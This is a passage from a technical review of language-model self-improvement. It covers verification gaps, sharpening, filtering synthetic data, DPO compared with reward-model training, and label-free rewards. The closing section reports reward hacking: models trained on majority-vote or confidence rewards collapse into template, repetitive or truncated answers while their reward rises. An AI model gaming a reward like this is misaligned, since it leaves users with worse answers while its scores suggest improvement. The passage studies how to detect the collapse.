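| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.28 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

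Checking the answer to a trivia question requires the same fact as writing it, so models of any size gain almost nothing from checking their own answers. Sudoku is hard to solve and easy to check, yet only models of about 70 billion parameters benefited from checking their solutions. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models lacked the reasoning needed to apply the rules, and had probably seen far less checking of sudoku than of mathematics in pretraining. An easy check therefore helps only if the evaluator can carry it out, as a ten-line program could for sudoku.

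The experiments also paired different models as generator and evaluator. For a given generator, the gap grew with the evaluator's size, and for a given evaluator it shrank as the generator got larger, because a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. Combining three methods and keeping only the answers that passed all of them raised the 72-billion-parameter model's gain to 3.7 points, from 2.5 with its best single method.

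Repeated self-improvement soon stopped working. Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters graded their own GSM8K answers and trained on the ones they accepted, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. At first, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the gap predicted, but only because they learned to write their answers in the required format. The chance that at least one of many samples was right also fell, perhaps because the models failed to recognise correct answers they rarely wrote.

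### Sharpening as stored search

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes self-improvement as a way to extract hidden knowledge, which a model holds but cannot easily use when it writes.

A language model can easily compute the probability of any answer it is given, but finding its most probable answer requires a search. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A with probability 0.6 and with token B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, and after B there is only one, so the four complete answers have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, starts with A and ends at an answer half as probable as the one that starts with B. Finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every model.

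Sharpening moves probability onto the answers that score highest under a self-reward. Huang and colleagues mainly study the simplest such reward, the logarithm of the original model's probability for the whole answer. One method samples N answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the model on it. This does the search during training and stores the result in the weights, so the model later needs only one attempt.

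Reinforcement learning can do the same. With this reward, the solution to the KL-penalised objective is proportional to π_base(y|x)^(1 + 1/β), where π_base is the original model. With β at 0.5, each probability is cubed and then normalised, so the answer starting with B rises from 0.4 to 0.73. Greedy decoding always finds an answer whose probability is above one half.

The number of samples the search needs depends on how often the model already writes the best answer. If the model writes it 1% of the time, 50 samples have about a 40% chance of including it, and about 300 samples have a 95% chance. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to the average of 1/π_base(y\*|x), where y\* is the most probable answer. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can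 avoid this requirement for some mathematically simple classes of model.

They tested the idea on seven general-purpose models, including Microsoft's Phi models and GPT-3.5, with questions in mathematics, logic and science. Choosing the most probable of up to 50 samples always beat drawing one at random, and it beat greedy decoding for many combinations of model and task. Fine-tuning Phi3.5-Mini on the chosen answers then raised its accuracy over greedy decoding by a relative 19% on MATH, but only 2% on GSM8K. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint of each run.

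Sharpening can't improve on the answer with the highest self-reward, and that answer may be wrong. If the answer starting with B is false, the same training still raises its probability to 0.73. In the experiments, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. Llama3.2-3B's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K the method selected short answers that left out useful reasoning. Nearly all the models answered most questions correctly at least once in 50 samples, so a better evaluator could have selected many more correct answers.

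Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how large this unused potential can be in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They trained a small transformer to predict the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. Its default prediction was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When they kept the 50 most probable candidates from a wider search, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%. The model often generated an accurate answer without ranking it first, so an outside check was needed to identify it.

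### Facts that a model recognises before it can recall them

Recognising a fact may sometimes be easier than recalling it, despite the near-zero trivia gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. During training, they asked each model for the missing answer and separately asked whether a proposed answer was right.

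Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. For a time, it could judge answers well above chance while recalling almost none of the facts. More training on the same facts usually closed this gap, though never for the smallest Phi-4 model. Training on unrelated facts then reopened it, because recall collapsed while verification accuracy declined more slowly. The gap therefore depends on how often and how recently a model saw a fact, as well as on the type of task.

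They found similar patterns in commercial models. When asked directly for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was correct 50% of the time. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. At these rates, if half the scores in a set were correct, 87% of those it accepted would be correct.

But the researchers supplied the incorrect scores in this test. A model is probably worse at rejecting its own mistakes, because the faulty memory that produced an answer also affects the check. Song and colleagues had models check their own answers, which may explain why they found almost no gap. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve recall or overall verification in the commercial models, as expected if the limit is stored knowledge rather than search.

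Davidson and colleagues also replaced factual answers the models had already learned. The models then wrote the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new and the old one. An evaluator with this fault would keep approving outdated answers. Giving it a current document would help, but taking more samples would not.

### Filtering a model's own training data

In the earlier example of recursive model collapse, each model copied a random sample of the previous model's answers, and the answers drifted until only one was left. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, warns that self-improvement loops create the conditions for this collapse. Selecting answers with an evaluator can prevent it, because the evaluator pushes every round in the same direction, while sampling errors are random.

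Feng and colleagues calculated how good the selection must be in an idealised problem with two possible labels and unlimited data. If a fraction p of the generated labels is wrong, and the evaluator keeps a share φ of right labels and ψ of wrong ones, the breakdown point is

p\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

With the rates used above, φ = 0.8 and ψ = 0.2, the breakdown point is 0.8, compared with 0.5 without selection. Below the breakdown point, most accepted labels are right and the model trained on them becomes perfectly accurate, but above it most are wrong and the model learns to give the wrong answer every time. Real tasks have more than two answers and limited data, so the change is more gradual.

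They then trained new eigenvalue models on the first model's predictions. Without a filter, a model trained on ten million predictions, 50 times the number of original examples, was worse than the model that generated them. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. Even with a filter that kept every good prediction and about half of the bad ones, the new model matched the original.

In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a set of news articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. Training on the generated summaries closest to the human-written ones worked best. Training on the closest eighth even beat training on the full set of human-written summaries.

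Surprisingly, selection by Llama-2 itself worked better than selection by Llama-3, a better summariser, whose choices were about as useful as random ones. Song and colleagues found that larger evaluators produce larger gaps, but their models graded answers, whereas Llama-3 kept the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability, which is a different skill from judging them. Llama-2's success was not pure self-improvement, because, as Feng and colleagues point out, the additional articles brought in new information even though they came without new human summaries.

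### When the evaluator keeps making the same mistakes

If the evaluator in the 1,000-answer example made its mistakes at random, a second round of filtering would raise accuracy from 63% to 87%, and a third to 96%. But real evaluators tend to repeat their mistakes. If this one made the same mistakes every time, every answer that passed the first round would also pass the second, and accuracy would stay at 63%.

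*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the long-run effect of a verifier's bias in linear regression. In a simplified, one-number example, the true value is 100 but the verifier accepts generated values near 103. A model that estimates 97 produces values scattered around 97, the verifier keeps mostly the higher ones, and the next estimate moves up. If each round halves the distance to 103, the estimates are 97, 100, 101.5 and 102.25. The error falls from 3 to 0, then grows back towards 3.

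Yi and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the centre of what the verifier accepts, provided that the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit. The estimate improves early on because filtering removes some of the random error left by a small original data set, though it also adds the verifier's bias. A model that starts with a large error can still end up much more accurate, but it converges to the true value only if the verifier is unbiased.

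They tested this on a model that generates images of handwritten digits, starting from 500 real images. The verifier, trained on 60,000 real images to tell real from generated ones, kept the 10% of the output it rated most realistic for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 of a model trained directly on all 60,000. Most of those 60,000 images had influenced the generator only through the verifier's choices. Without filtering, the images degraded severely, and with verifiers trained on less data, progress stopped early or reversed.

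Similarly, when a small language model trained over 15 rounds on the one-eighth of its news summaries that best matched human ones, its scores rose and then levelled off. Without this selection, its scores fluctuated around the starting level.

### When the evaluator is right but the samples are not varied enough

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studied a verifier in linear regression that has access to the true answers and accepts any response within a set tolerance. Even with this verifier, stricter checking did not always produce a better model.

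Part of the reason is that filtering also changes which questions remain in the training data. Suppose a model predicts 4 where the truth is 3, and the tolerance is 0.5. If its responses barely vary, the verifier rejects all of them and the question drops out. The accepted data then consist mostly of questions the model already answers well, and its initial error stays about the same size. With more random variation, the model occasionally answers 3.2, which passes, and training on that answer reduces the error. If the responses vary too much, however, few of them pass. Sheen and Zhou found that prediction error was lowest at an intermediate level of variation.

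The effect of stricter checking also depends on whether training updates all of the model's weights or only some. When it updates only some, a tighter tolerance makes the accepted responses more accurate but leaves fewer of them to average out the errors from the frozen weights, so prediction error can first fall and then rise as the tolerance tightens. When training updates all the weights, repeated rounds shrink the original error geometrically if the tolerance is small compared with the noise, but slowly if the tolerance is loose.

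One experiment on real data used a linear model to predict human ratings of how similar two sentences are, on a scale from 0 to 5. Noise was added to the model's predictions, and the model was retrained on those that stayed close to the human ratings. Test error was lowest when both the noise and the strictness of the check were intermediate. When the number of accepted examples was fixed at 3,048, a strict check worked best, again with intermediate noise. This suggests that much of the harm from strict checking came from having fewer examples.

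## Why train an evaluator first instead of training the generator directly?

Human comparisons can train the generator directly, without a separate evaluator. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a single supervised loss. In theory, DPO can produce the same generator as training a reward model and then optimising against it, but the two-stage method often works better in practice, probably because learning a good evaluator takes less data than learning a good generator.

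### DPO's implicit reward

The derivation starts from the solution to the KL-penalised objective, π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. DPO then puts the generator in training, π, in the place of π\*. As Liu and colleagues show, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B becomes

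P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β · log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)])

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the comparisons, as reward-model training does. The implicit reward is β · log(π/π_ref), which is positive for answers that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable.

In the PRISM example, the reward model's scores for the two answers about South Africa differed by 1.5. With β at 0.5, to encode the same difference in a generator, training must multiply the odds of Ramaphosa over Zuma by e³, or about 20, which raises them from 5:3 to about 33:1.

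The DPO loss depends on the generator only through the ratio of the probabilities it gives the preferred and rejected answers. A generator that gives them probabilities of 0.66 and 0.02 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.33 and 0.01, although the second puts two thirds of its probability on answers that no annotator compared. A reward model could score those other answers whenever the generator wrote them, but DPO on a fixed set of comparisons never samples them.

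### When both routes reach the same generator

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the reward model makes no difference to the result if the optimisation is exact and the evaluator and generator can represent the same reward functions. A generator π represents the reward function log π(y|x). The simplest version of the theorem has no reference model and rewards the generator for entropy instead.

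The proof has two steps. Reward-model training finds the function r that makes the observed comparisons most probable, and direct training finds the function log π that does so. Both use the same criterion to choose from the same set of functions, so they choose the same one, and r = log π. Reinforcement learning then finds the generator closest to the distribution proportional to exp(r). Since exp(log π) = π, this is the generator that direct training had already found.

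The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, however unevenly they cover the possible answers. The version with a reference model also requires a generator flexible enough to represent the best solution among all possible generators. The theorem is consistent with the data-processing inequality, since the reward model learns only from the comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result about self-play fine-tuning, which treats a human-written text as the preferred answer and the model's own sample as the rejected one. With a linear loss, the model's samples all receive the same reward, so their average effect on the update is zero, as in the earlier constant-reward case. The average update is therefore the same as in simple imitation of the human texts.

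### A controlled comparison

To test whether the theorem holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on the Reddit summarisation data Stiennon and colleagues collected. They fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 human-written summaries and then used about 93,000 comparisons. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the generator and learned from the same comparisons.

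The two-stage route used a method called online DPO. The generator wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new preferred and rejected pair for the ordinary DPO loss. The two routes therefore had the same loss and settings, and differed only in their training pairs. Training used the order of the summaries but not their scores, so reward variance cannot explain any difference between the routes.

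OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference gives these win rates, in percent, from three training seeds:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human summaries only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO, one pass through the data | 49.7 | 54.9 |
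| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the imitation model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

One pass of DPO takes as many training steps as online DPO from the imitation model, but online DPO's win rate was 6.4 points higher for the smaller model and 5.9 points higher for the larger. DPO followed by online DPO also beat two passes of DPO, by 7.1 points. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points in a single run over 600 posts, but the gap appeared at both sizes and over several seeds, which makes it less likely to be noise. Swamy and colleagues had also tuned ordinary DPO carefully, and it scored well above earlier published results. To check that the generator was not just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, they measured the training objective, and a round of online DPO improved that too.

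The reward model in this experiment has separate weights and a separate task, but it has no information that direct training lacked. The result is therefore evidence that a separate training stage helps, but not evidence for the value of an independent source of judgment, such as new human labels or a test.

### Explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues examined several reasons that researchers had already proposed for the gap. One is that answers from the current generator are better training material than old answers from other models. Swamy and colleagues object that a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels the new answers, so the new pairs contain no new human judgments. In principle, one could also compute the best generator for a given reward model without sampling from the generator, so fresh samples are not logically necessary. They could still help a real optimiser.

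A second explanation is that DPO measures the generator's distance from the reference model only on the answers in its data. Theory shows that it therefore needs comparisons covering more of the possible answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they point out that other researchers have added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without fully closing the gap, and that a method called SimPO does well on several benchmarks with no reference model. They also note that both routes in their experiment used the same regulariser. This last argument is weaker, because online DPO applies the regulariser to the generator's own answers, while ordinary DPO applies it to old ones.

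Swamy and colleagues tested whether extra training pairs make the optimisation easier even when they are redundant, just as filling in more digits makes a sudoku easier to solve even if the original digits already determine the solution. They nearly tripled the number of training pairs for online DPO, using additional posts, and the win rate hardly changed.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data, and the original comparisons included summaries from many different models. Swamy and colleagues built a narrower data set by taking summaries only from the imitation model and having GPT-4o choose the winners. Online DPO starting from the DPO model still improved on it, which counts against this explanation. However, online DPO starting from the imitation model only matched ordinary DPO. Its earlier advantage disappeared once the initial comparisons came from the model being trained,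 so the benefit of fresh samples may still be part of the answer.

The fifth candidate explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. The researchers trained three evaluators on the same comparisons: an ordinary reward model, one that sums the generator's log-probabilities with no reference model, and DPO's implicit reward. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices best and the implicit reward predicted them worst. The evaluators ranked in the same order when each had to pick the best of many summaries from a generator. Reward models do generalise better, but they are already more accurate on comparisons like those they trained on, which still needs an explanation.

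### Why an evaluator can be easier to learn

Swamy and colleagues argue that for many tasks the evaluator is a simpler function than the generator that would score highest under it. The evaluator only has to score a finished answer, while the generator has to choose each token taking into account everything it is likely to write afterwards.

Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the reward is 1 if the second is "yes" and 0 otherwise. An evaluator needs only the second token to compute the reward. Suppose also that the reference model writes "yes" 90% of the time after the first token "a" and 10% of the time after "b". Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the best generator multiplies a token's probability by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations. With β at 0.5, this factor is 6.75 for "a" and 1.64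 for "b", so the generator must raise the odds of "a" over "b" about fourfold, even though the first token has no effect on the reward.

It needs a factor like this for every possible first token and, in a longer answer, for every possible beginning. DPO has to learn all these factors from the comparisons. A reward model only has to learn the rule about the second token, and reinforcement learning then computes the factors from that rule.

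Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so simplicity matters even though both networks in the experiment had the same size and could represent equally complicated functions. On this account, the first stage finds a fairly simple reward model, and the second stage returns only generators that are optimal for simple reward models. Direct training searches among all generators. If it could be restricted to generators that are optimal for simple rewards, the two methods would again give the same result, provided that the second stage loses nothing. Swamy and colleagues proved this too, but they know of no way to impose the restriction other than training in two stages.

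On this account, training a reward model first reduces the number of comparisons needed if a fairly simple rule explains people's preferences. That seems to be true of summarisation. When reward models chose the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the generator did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did not do noticeably better. Song and colleagues found that larger evaluators did better, but their models graded mathematics and had not been trained on comparisons.

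### Tasks where the advantage should disappear

If this account is right, two-stage training should lose its advantage when evaluating is about as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require little planning. GPT-4o produced and ranked the training pairs. Online DPO raised the DPO model's win rate by at most about one percentage point, measured on 6,000 posts.

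The second task replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. An exact evaluator would need the reference summary for every post, and a generator with the same information could copy that summary. Online DPO did not improve the score on this task. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so the model could still improve.

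Both results match the prediction, but each could have an explanation other than the relative difficulty of the two tasks. The 25 samples were drawn at a low temperature, which strongly favours the most probable tokens, so many of the two-word summaries of a post were probably identical. That would have left little for the reward model to rank. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model did not receive the reference summaries as input, so it may just have been a poor evaluator.

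If this account is right, the gap should also close once there are enough comparisons to determine the best generator directly. In the 2025 version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the data, and the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They conclude that closing it for summarisation would take far more comparisons than the data set contains. A constant gap is consistent with this, but also with most of the other explanations.

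### When direct training does as well or better

Shi and colleagues worked out whether training an evaluator first or training the generator directly gives better results when one of the models is too limited to represent what it should learn. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so any differences in the results come only from what each model can represent.

| | Evaluator can represent the true reward | Evaluator cannot |
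|---|---|---|
| Generator can represent the best solution | Both routes reach it | DPO reaches it, two-stage training may not |
| Generator cannot | Two-stage training finds the best available generator, DPO may not | Either route can win |

If the evaluator is too limited to represent the true reward function but the generator is not, training the evaluator first passes its errors on to the generator. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids these errors by training the generator directly on preference data. If both models are limited but can represent the same reward functions, the two methods perform equally well.

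When a generator is too limited to separate some answers, DPO can raise the probability of an answer that optimising the true rewards would lower. Suppose four answers start out equally likely, with true rewards of 0 for A, 6 for B, and −2 for each of C and D, and the generator must give B, C and D equal probability. Annotators compare every pair equally often. A beats C and D 88% of the time and almost never beats B, so it wins 59% of its comparisons. With β at 1, DPO therefore raises A's probability from 25% to 32%, but optimising the true rewards would lower it to 15%, because the other three answers have an average reward of 0.67. The results differ because DPO fits how often an answer wins, while the average reward also depends on how much better or worse the answer is.

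The outcome can also depend on which pairs the annotators compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) writes DPO's objective as a sum over pairs of answers, with each pair weighted by how often it was compared. If half of A's comparisons had been with B, DPO would have lowered A to 21%. If the generator could represent all four rewards, the weights would not matter, because one solution would fit every pair exactly.

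In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, a reward model supplies the labels for online DPO, whereas in Shi and colleagues' theory, online DPO uses new comparisons based on people's true preferences. Even with these comparisons, it can't always close the gap when only the generator is limited. When both models are limited in the same way, it can beat ordinary DPO and two-stage training.

### How many comparisons each route needs

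With limited data, training a reward model first can be more accurate than training the generator directly, even if both models can represent the right solution. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error can fall to the order of k · log(d)/n, but DPO's stays at the order of d/n or higher. As in the "yes" example, the values the generator must learn combine the reward with the reference model's probabilities, so they can depend on all d features even when the reward depends on only a few.

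Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough for an effective reward model. With 4,096 features, as in LLaMA 7B, k · log(d) is then about a third to two thirds of d. This would be a useful but modest saving if the constants in the two formulas were similar.

The result is also limited because the best rate for the reward model requires a strict cap on the number of features it uses, and finding the best small subset quickly becomes impractical as d grows. Shi and colleagues guarantee only an error of the order of the square root of k · log(d)/n for a practical alternative. Their lower bound for DPO applies when n is at least around d², and with that many comparisons the practical method's guarantee is no better than DPO's. The task therefore shows that a reward can be easier to learn than a generator, but not how much data a real system would save.

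Their experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, agree with the theory. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When the two-stage route had this exact reward and half of the generator's layers were frozen, it beat online DPO. When they instead trained only the last block and output layer of a reward model and left the generator unrestricted, online DPO won. When they restricted both the generator and the reward model, the two-stage route lost because its reward model was too weak.

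They also trained reward models and DPO models on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety data set. When comparisons were scarce, the reward models learned the preferences better than the DPO models did. This result, from a different model family and task, supports Swamy and colleagues' finding about held-out human choices, although both studies used small models.

Shi and colleagues cite two larger studies in which two-stage training with a good reward model beat DPO. They also cite the original DPO paper, in which DPO beat PPO, but suggest that the reward model there was relatively weak. The results of these comparisons therefore depend heavily on the quality of the reward model, and a result with one reward model isn't enough to tell which method is better.

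*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives only weak additional evidence. It used a reward model's scores to reweight a small set of candidate answers, then trained the generator to match the new weights. With a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and three seeds, the generator favoured the preferred answer in 56.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 52.4% for DPO and 50% for guessing. The test measured how the generators ranked existing answers, not the quality of what they wrote. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary and note that DPO had no reward model, so a fairer comparison would be with PPO using the same one. They do not argue that either route is always better.

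### The cost of the extra stage

DPO also needs much less computation. PPO typically uses four networks: the generator, the reference model, the reward model and a network that predicts rewards. DPO uses only the first two and generates no text during training. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO is simpler to implement and more stable. GRPO reduces DPO's advantage by removing the network that predicts rewards, but it still has to generate and score answers. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, 25 summaries per post for about 93,000 comparisons could mean generating up to 2.3 million summaries before any further training of the generator.

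The savings matter most when the generator is flexible enough to fit the preferences and comparisons are plentiful. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues recommend considering an explicit reward model when comparisons are scarce or robustness to modelling errors is a priority. A developer who already has a reward model can also use it to improve a DPO-trained generator without collecting more human judgments, as Swamy and colleagues did.

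## What happens when confidence or majority vote is the reward?

Rewarding a model for its own confidence, or for agreeing with its own majority vote, usually improves its answers at first. But if training continues over many problems, accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising. These rewards need neither human comparisons nor an answer key, so they are much cheaper than the methods in the last section. However, they only measure how strongly the model prefers an answer, which may be wrong.

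### Two kinds of reward without labels

Certainty rewards are computed from the probabilities the generator assigned while writing an answer. The simplest is the probability of the whole answer, or its logarithm. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the negative entropy of the next-token distributions, so an answer scores well if the model put most of the probability on a few tokens at each step. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses self-certainty, the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's next-token distribution.

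Agreement rewards compare several answers to the same question. With majority vote, the generator writes, say, 32 answers and a program extracts the final result from each. Answers with the most common result score 1 and the rest score 0. The program must tell whether two results match, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays. Researchers call the method test-time reinforcement learning when the training questions are the test questions.

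### Rewarding log-probability minimises entropy

If the reward is log π(y|x), the average reward is

E[log π(y|x)] = Σ π(y|x) · log π(y|x) = −H(π)

where H is the entropy of the generator's answers. Raising the average reward is therefore the same as lowering the entropy.

The reward changes whenever the generator does, but an optimiser that treats the scores as fixed during a step still follows the exact gradient of −H. The gradient of −H = Σ π log π is Σ log π · ∇π + Σ π · ∇log π, and the second part equals ∇Σπ, which is zero, as in the constant-reward case. Entropy reaches its minimum of zero when the model always gives the same answer to a question, whichever answer that is.

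A KL penalty prevents this only if it is strong. With the penalty, the objective becomes

(β − 1) · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)]

When β is greater than 1, the best generator's probabilities are proportional to π_ref^(β/(β−1)). When β is 2, this squares each probability before normalising, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. When β is 1 or less, the objective no longer rewards variety, and the best generator always gives the reference model's most probable answer.

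### The majority-vote update

Suppose the vote selects answer a, and the generator gives a with probability p. Every text ending in a then earns one point more than the others, so the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of a by e^(1/β):

p_new/(1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

With β = 1 and p = 0.60, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.08, which is a probability of 0.80. If the updated model becomes the reference for the next round, the probability rises to 0.92 after the second round and 0.97 after the third. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the numbers are the same whether a is right or wrong.

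He and colleagues proved that repeating the update drives p towards 1, provided that a stays the majority answer. The texts that end in a keep their relative probabilities, so in theory the model stops giving other answers but keeps its different ways of reaching a. In practice, training takes only one gradient step per round, which makes only part of the update.

If the original model stayed the reference throughout, the probability would stop at 0.80. In practice, the penalty is usually far too weak to help. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a coefficient of 0.001, which would allow the odds to grow by a factor of e^1000.

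### Which answer wins

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error in majority voting. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a different answer may win the vote by chance because the sample is small. Drawing more answers per question reduces only the second error.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often chance changes the winner. If two answers start close together and each answer has its own logit, the runner-up wins with probability of about

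1 − Φ(gap/(σ · √η))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the initial difference between the two logits, η is the step size and σ measures the noise in the votes. Cutting the step size to a quarter doubles the number of standard deviations that the runner-up must make up. In a simulated question with two close leaders and eight votes per step, the runner-up won 30% of the runs.

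In a real network the answers share parameters, so lowering the logit of an unpopular answer also changes the logits of the two leading answers, often by different amounts. Hwang and colleagues measured these effects before training three Qwen and Llama models on ten-option questions, then simulated how the answers would compete on each question. Their forecasts of whether the initially leading answer would win were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. In 1,792 cases where they continued training after one answer had passed 95%, no other answer overtook it. The experiments used single-letter answers, so the forecasts may not carry over to long written solutions.

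### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority vote as the reward on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, it kept pace at first, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the other model's final performance and then collapsed.

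As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the divergence from the original model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote what looked like random tokens, followed by the same template answer to almost every prompt. When all the sampled answers to a prompt are the same, each one matches the majority vote and earns the maximum reward.

The votes may not account for all of the early gain, since the same model also improved with random rewards in experiments by Shao and colleagues. The collapse is easier to attribute to the votes, because the model kept improving when it was trained on the true answers to the same problems.

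He et al. compared five rewards on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also with the DAPO problems. All five produced early gains and a later decline, but the declines looked different.

| Reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass through the data |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass through the data |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short |
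| Average log-probability per token | Answers filled up with repetition |
| Negative entropy per token | Answers filled up with repetition |

If the reward is the probability a model gives its whole answer, it favours short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. If each token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer has probability 0.35 and a hundred-token answer has 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive but favours repetition, because repeated text is very predictable and raises the average. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, entropy minimisation made a weak model write the same character whatever the prompt.

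He and colleagues then combined the settings that had kept training most stable, but the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. *Checking the Checkers* describes a majority-vote run in which the training reward rose while the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps. In another run, the training reward also rose while the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

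Researchers therefore can't use the reward to see a collapse coming, but they can use a few labelled problems. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so they could choose when to stop training by checking the model's answers to 1% of the DAPO problems against the true answers.

He and colleagues tested how soon seven models collapse when trained with majority vote as the reward. Under settings that speed up collapse, the share of correct rewards fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps, depending on the model. The models that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. The test needs no answer key and used less than a fifth as many tokens as the ordinary training.

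In one experiment, the model was trained separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. The correctness of its most probable answer changed in only 3 runs, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most probable. In the two runs that corrected an error, the sample with the highest reward had usually been right, even though the model's most probable answer was wrong.

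### Small training sets

A model is much more likely to collapse when it trains on many problems than on few. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority vote as the reward, on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. Every run lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and ended in reward hacking with 512 or more. None of the three runs with 32 problems collapsed, while all three with 512 did.

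When the training set has only 32 problems, the model sees each one 600 times, and its votes soon become unanimous. Every answer then earns the same reward, so the updates stop. With 16,384 problems, it sees each one about once, and new disagreements keep producing updates. Shafayat and colleagues also used unanimous voting to explain why accuracy stayed high in their test-time training on 30 competition problems, even though the model settled on a single answer to nearly every problem. Small sets also change the model less overall, according to He and colleagues. After 600 steps, its divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

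Test sets are often small, so test-time training is a fairly safe use of these rewards. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition, accuracy rose and then held steady, both on those problems and on problems from another competition.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Majority vote helps most when the majority is usually right. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of the much harder AIME 2024 problems.

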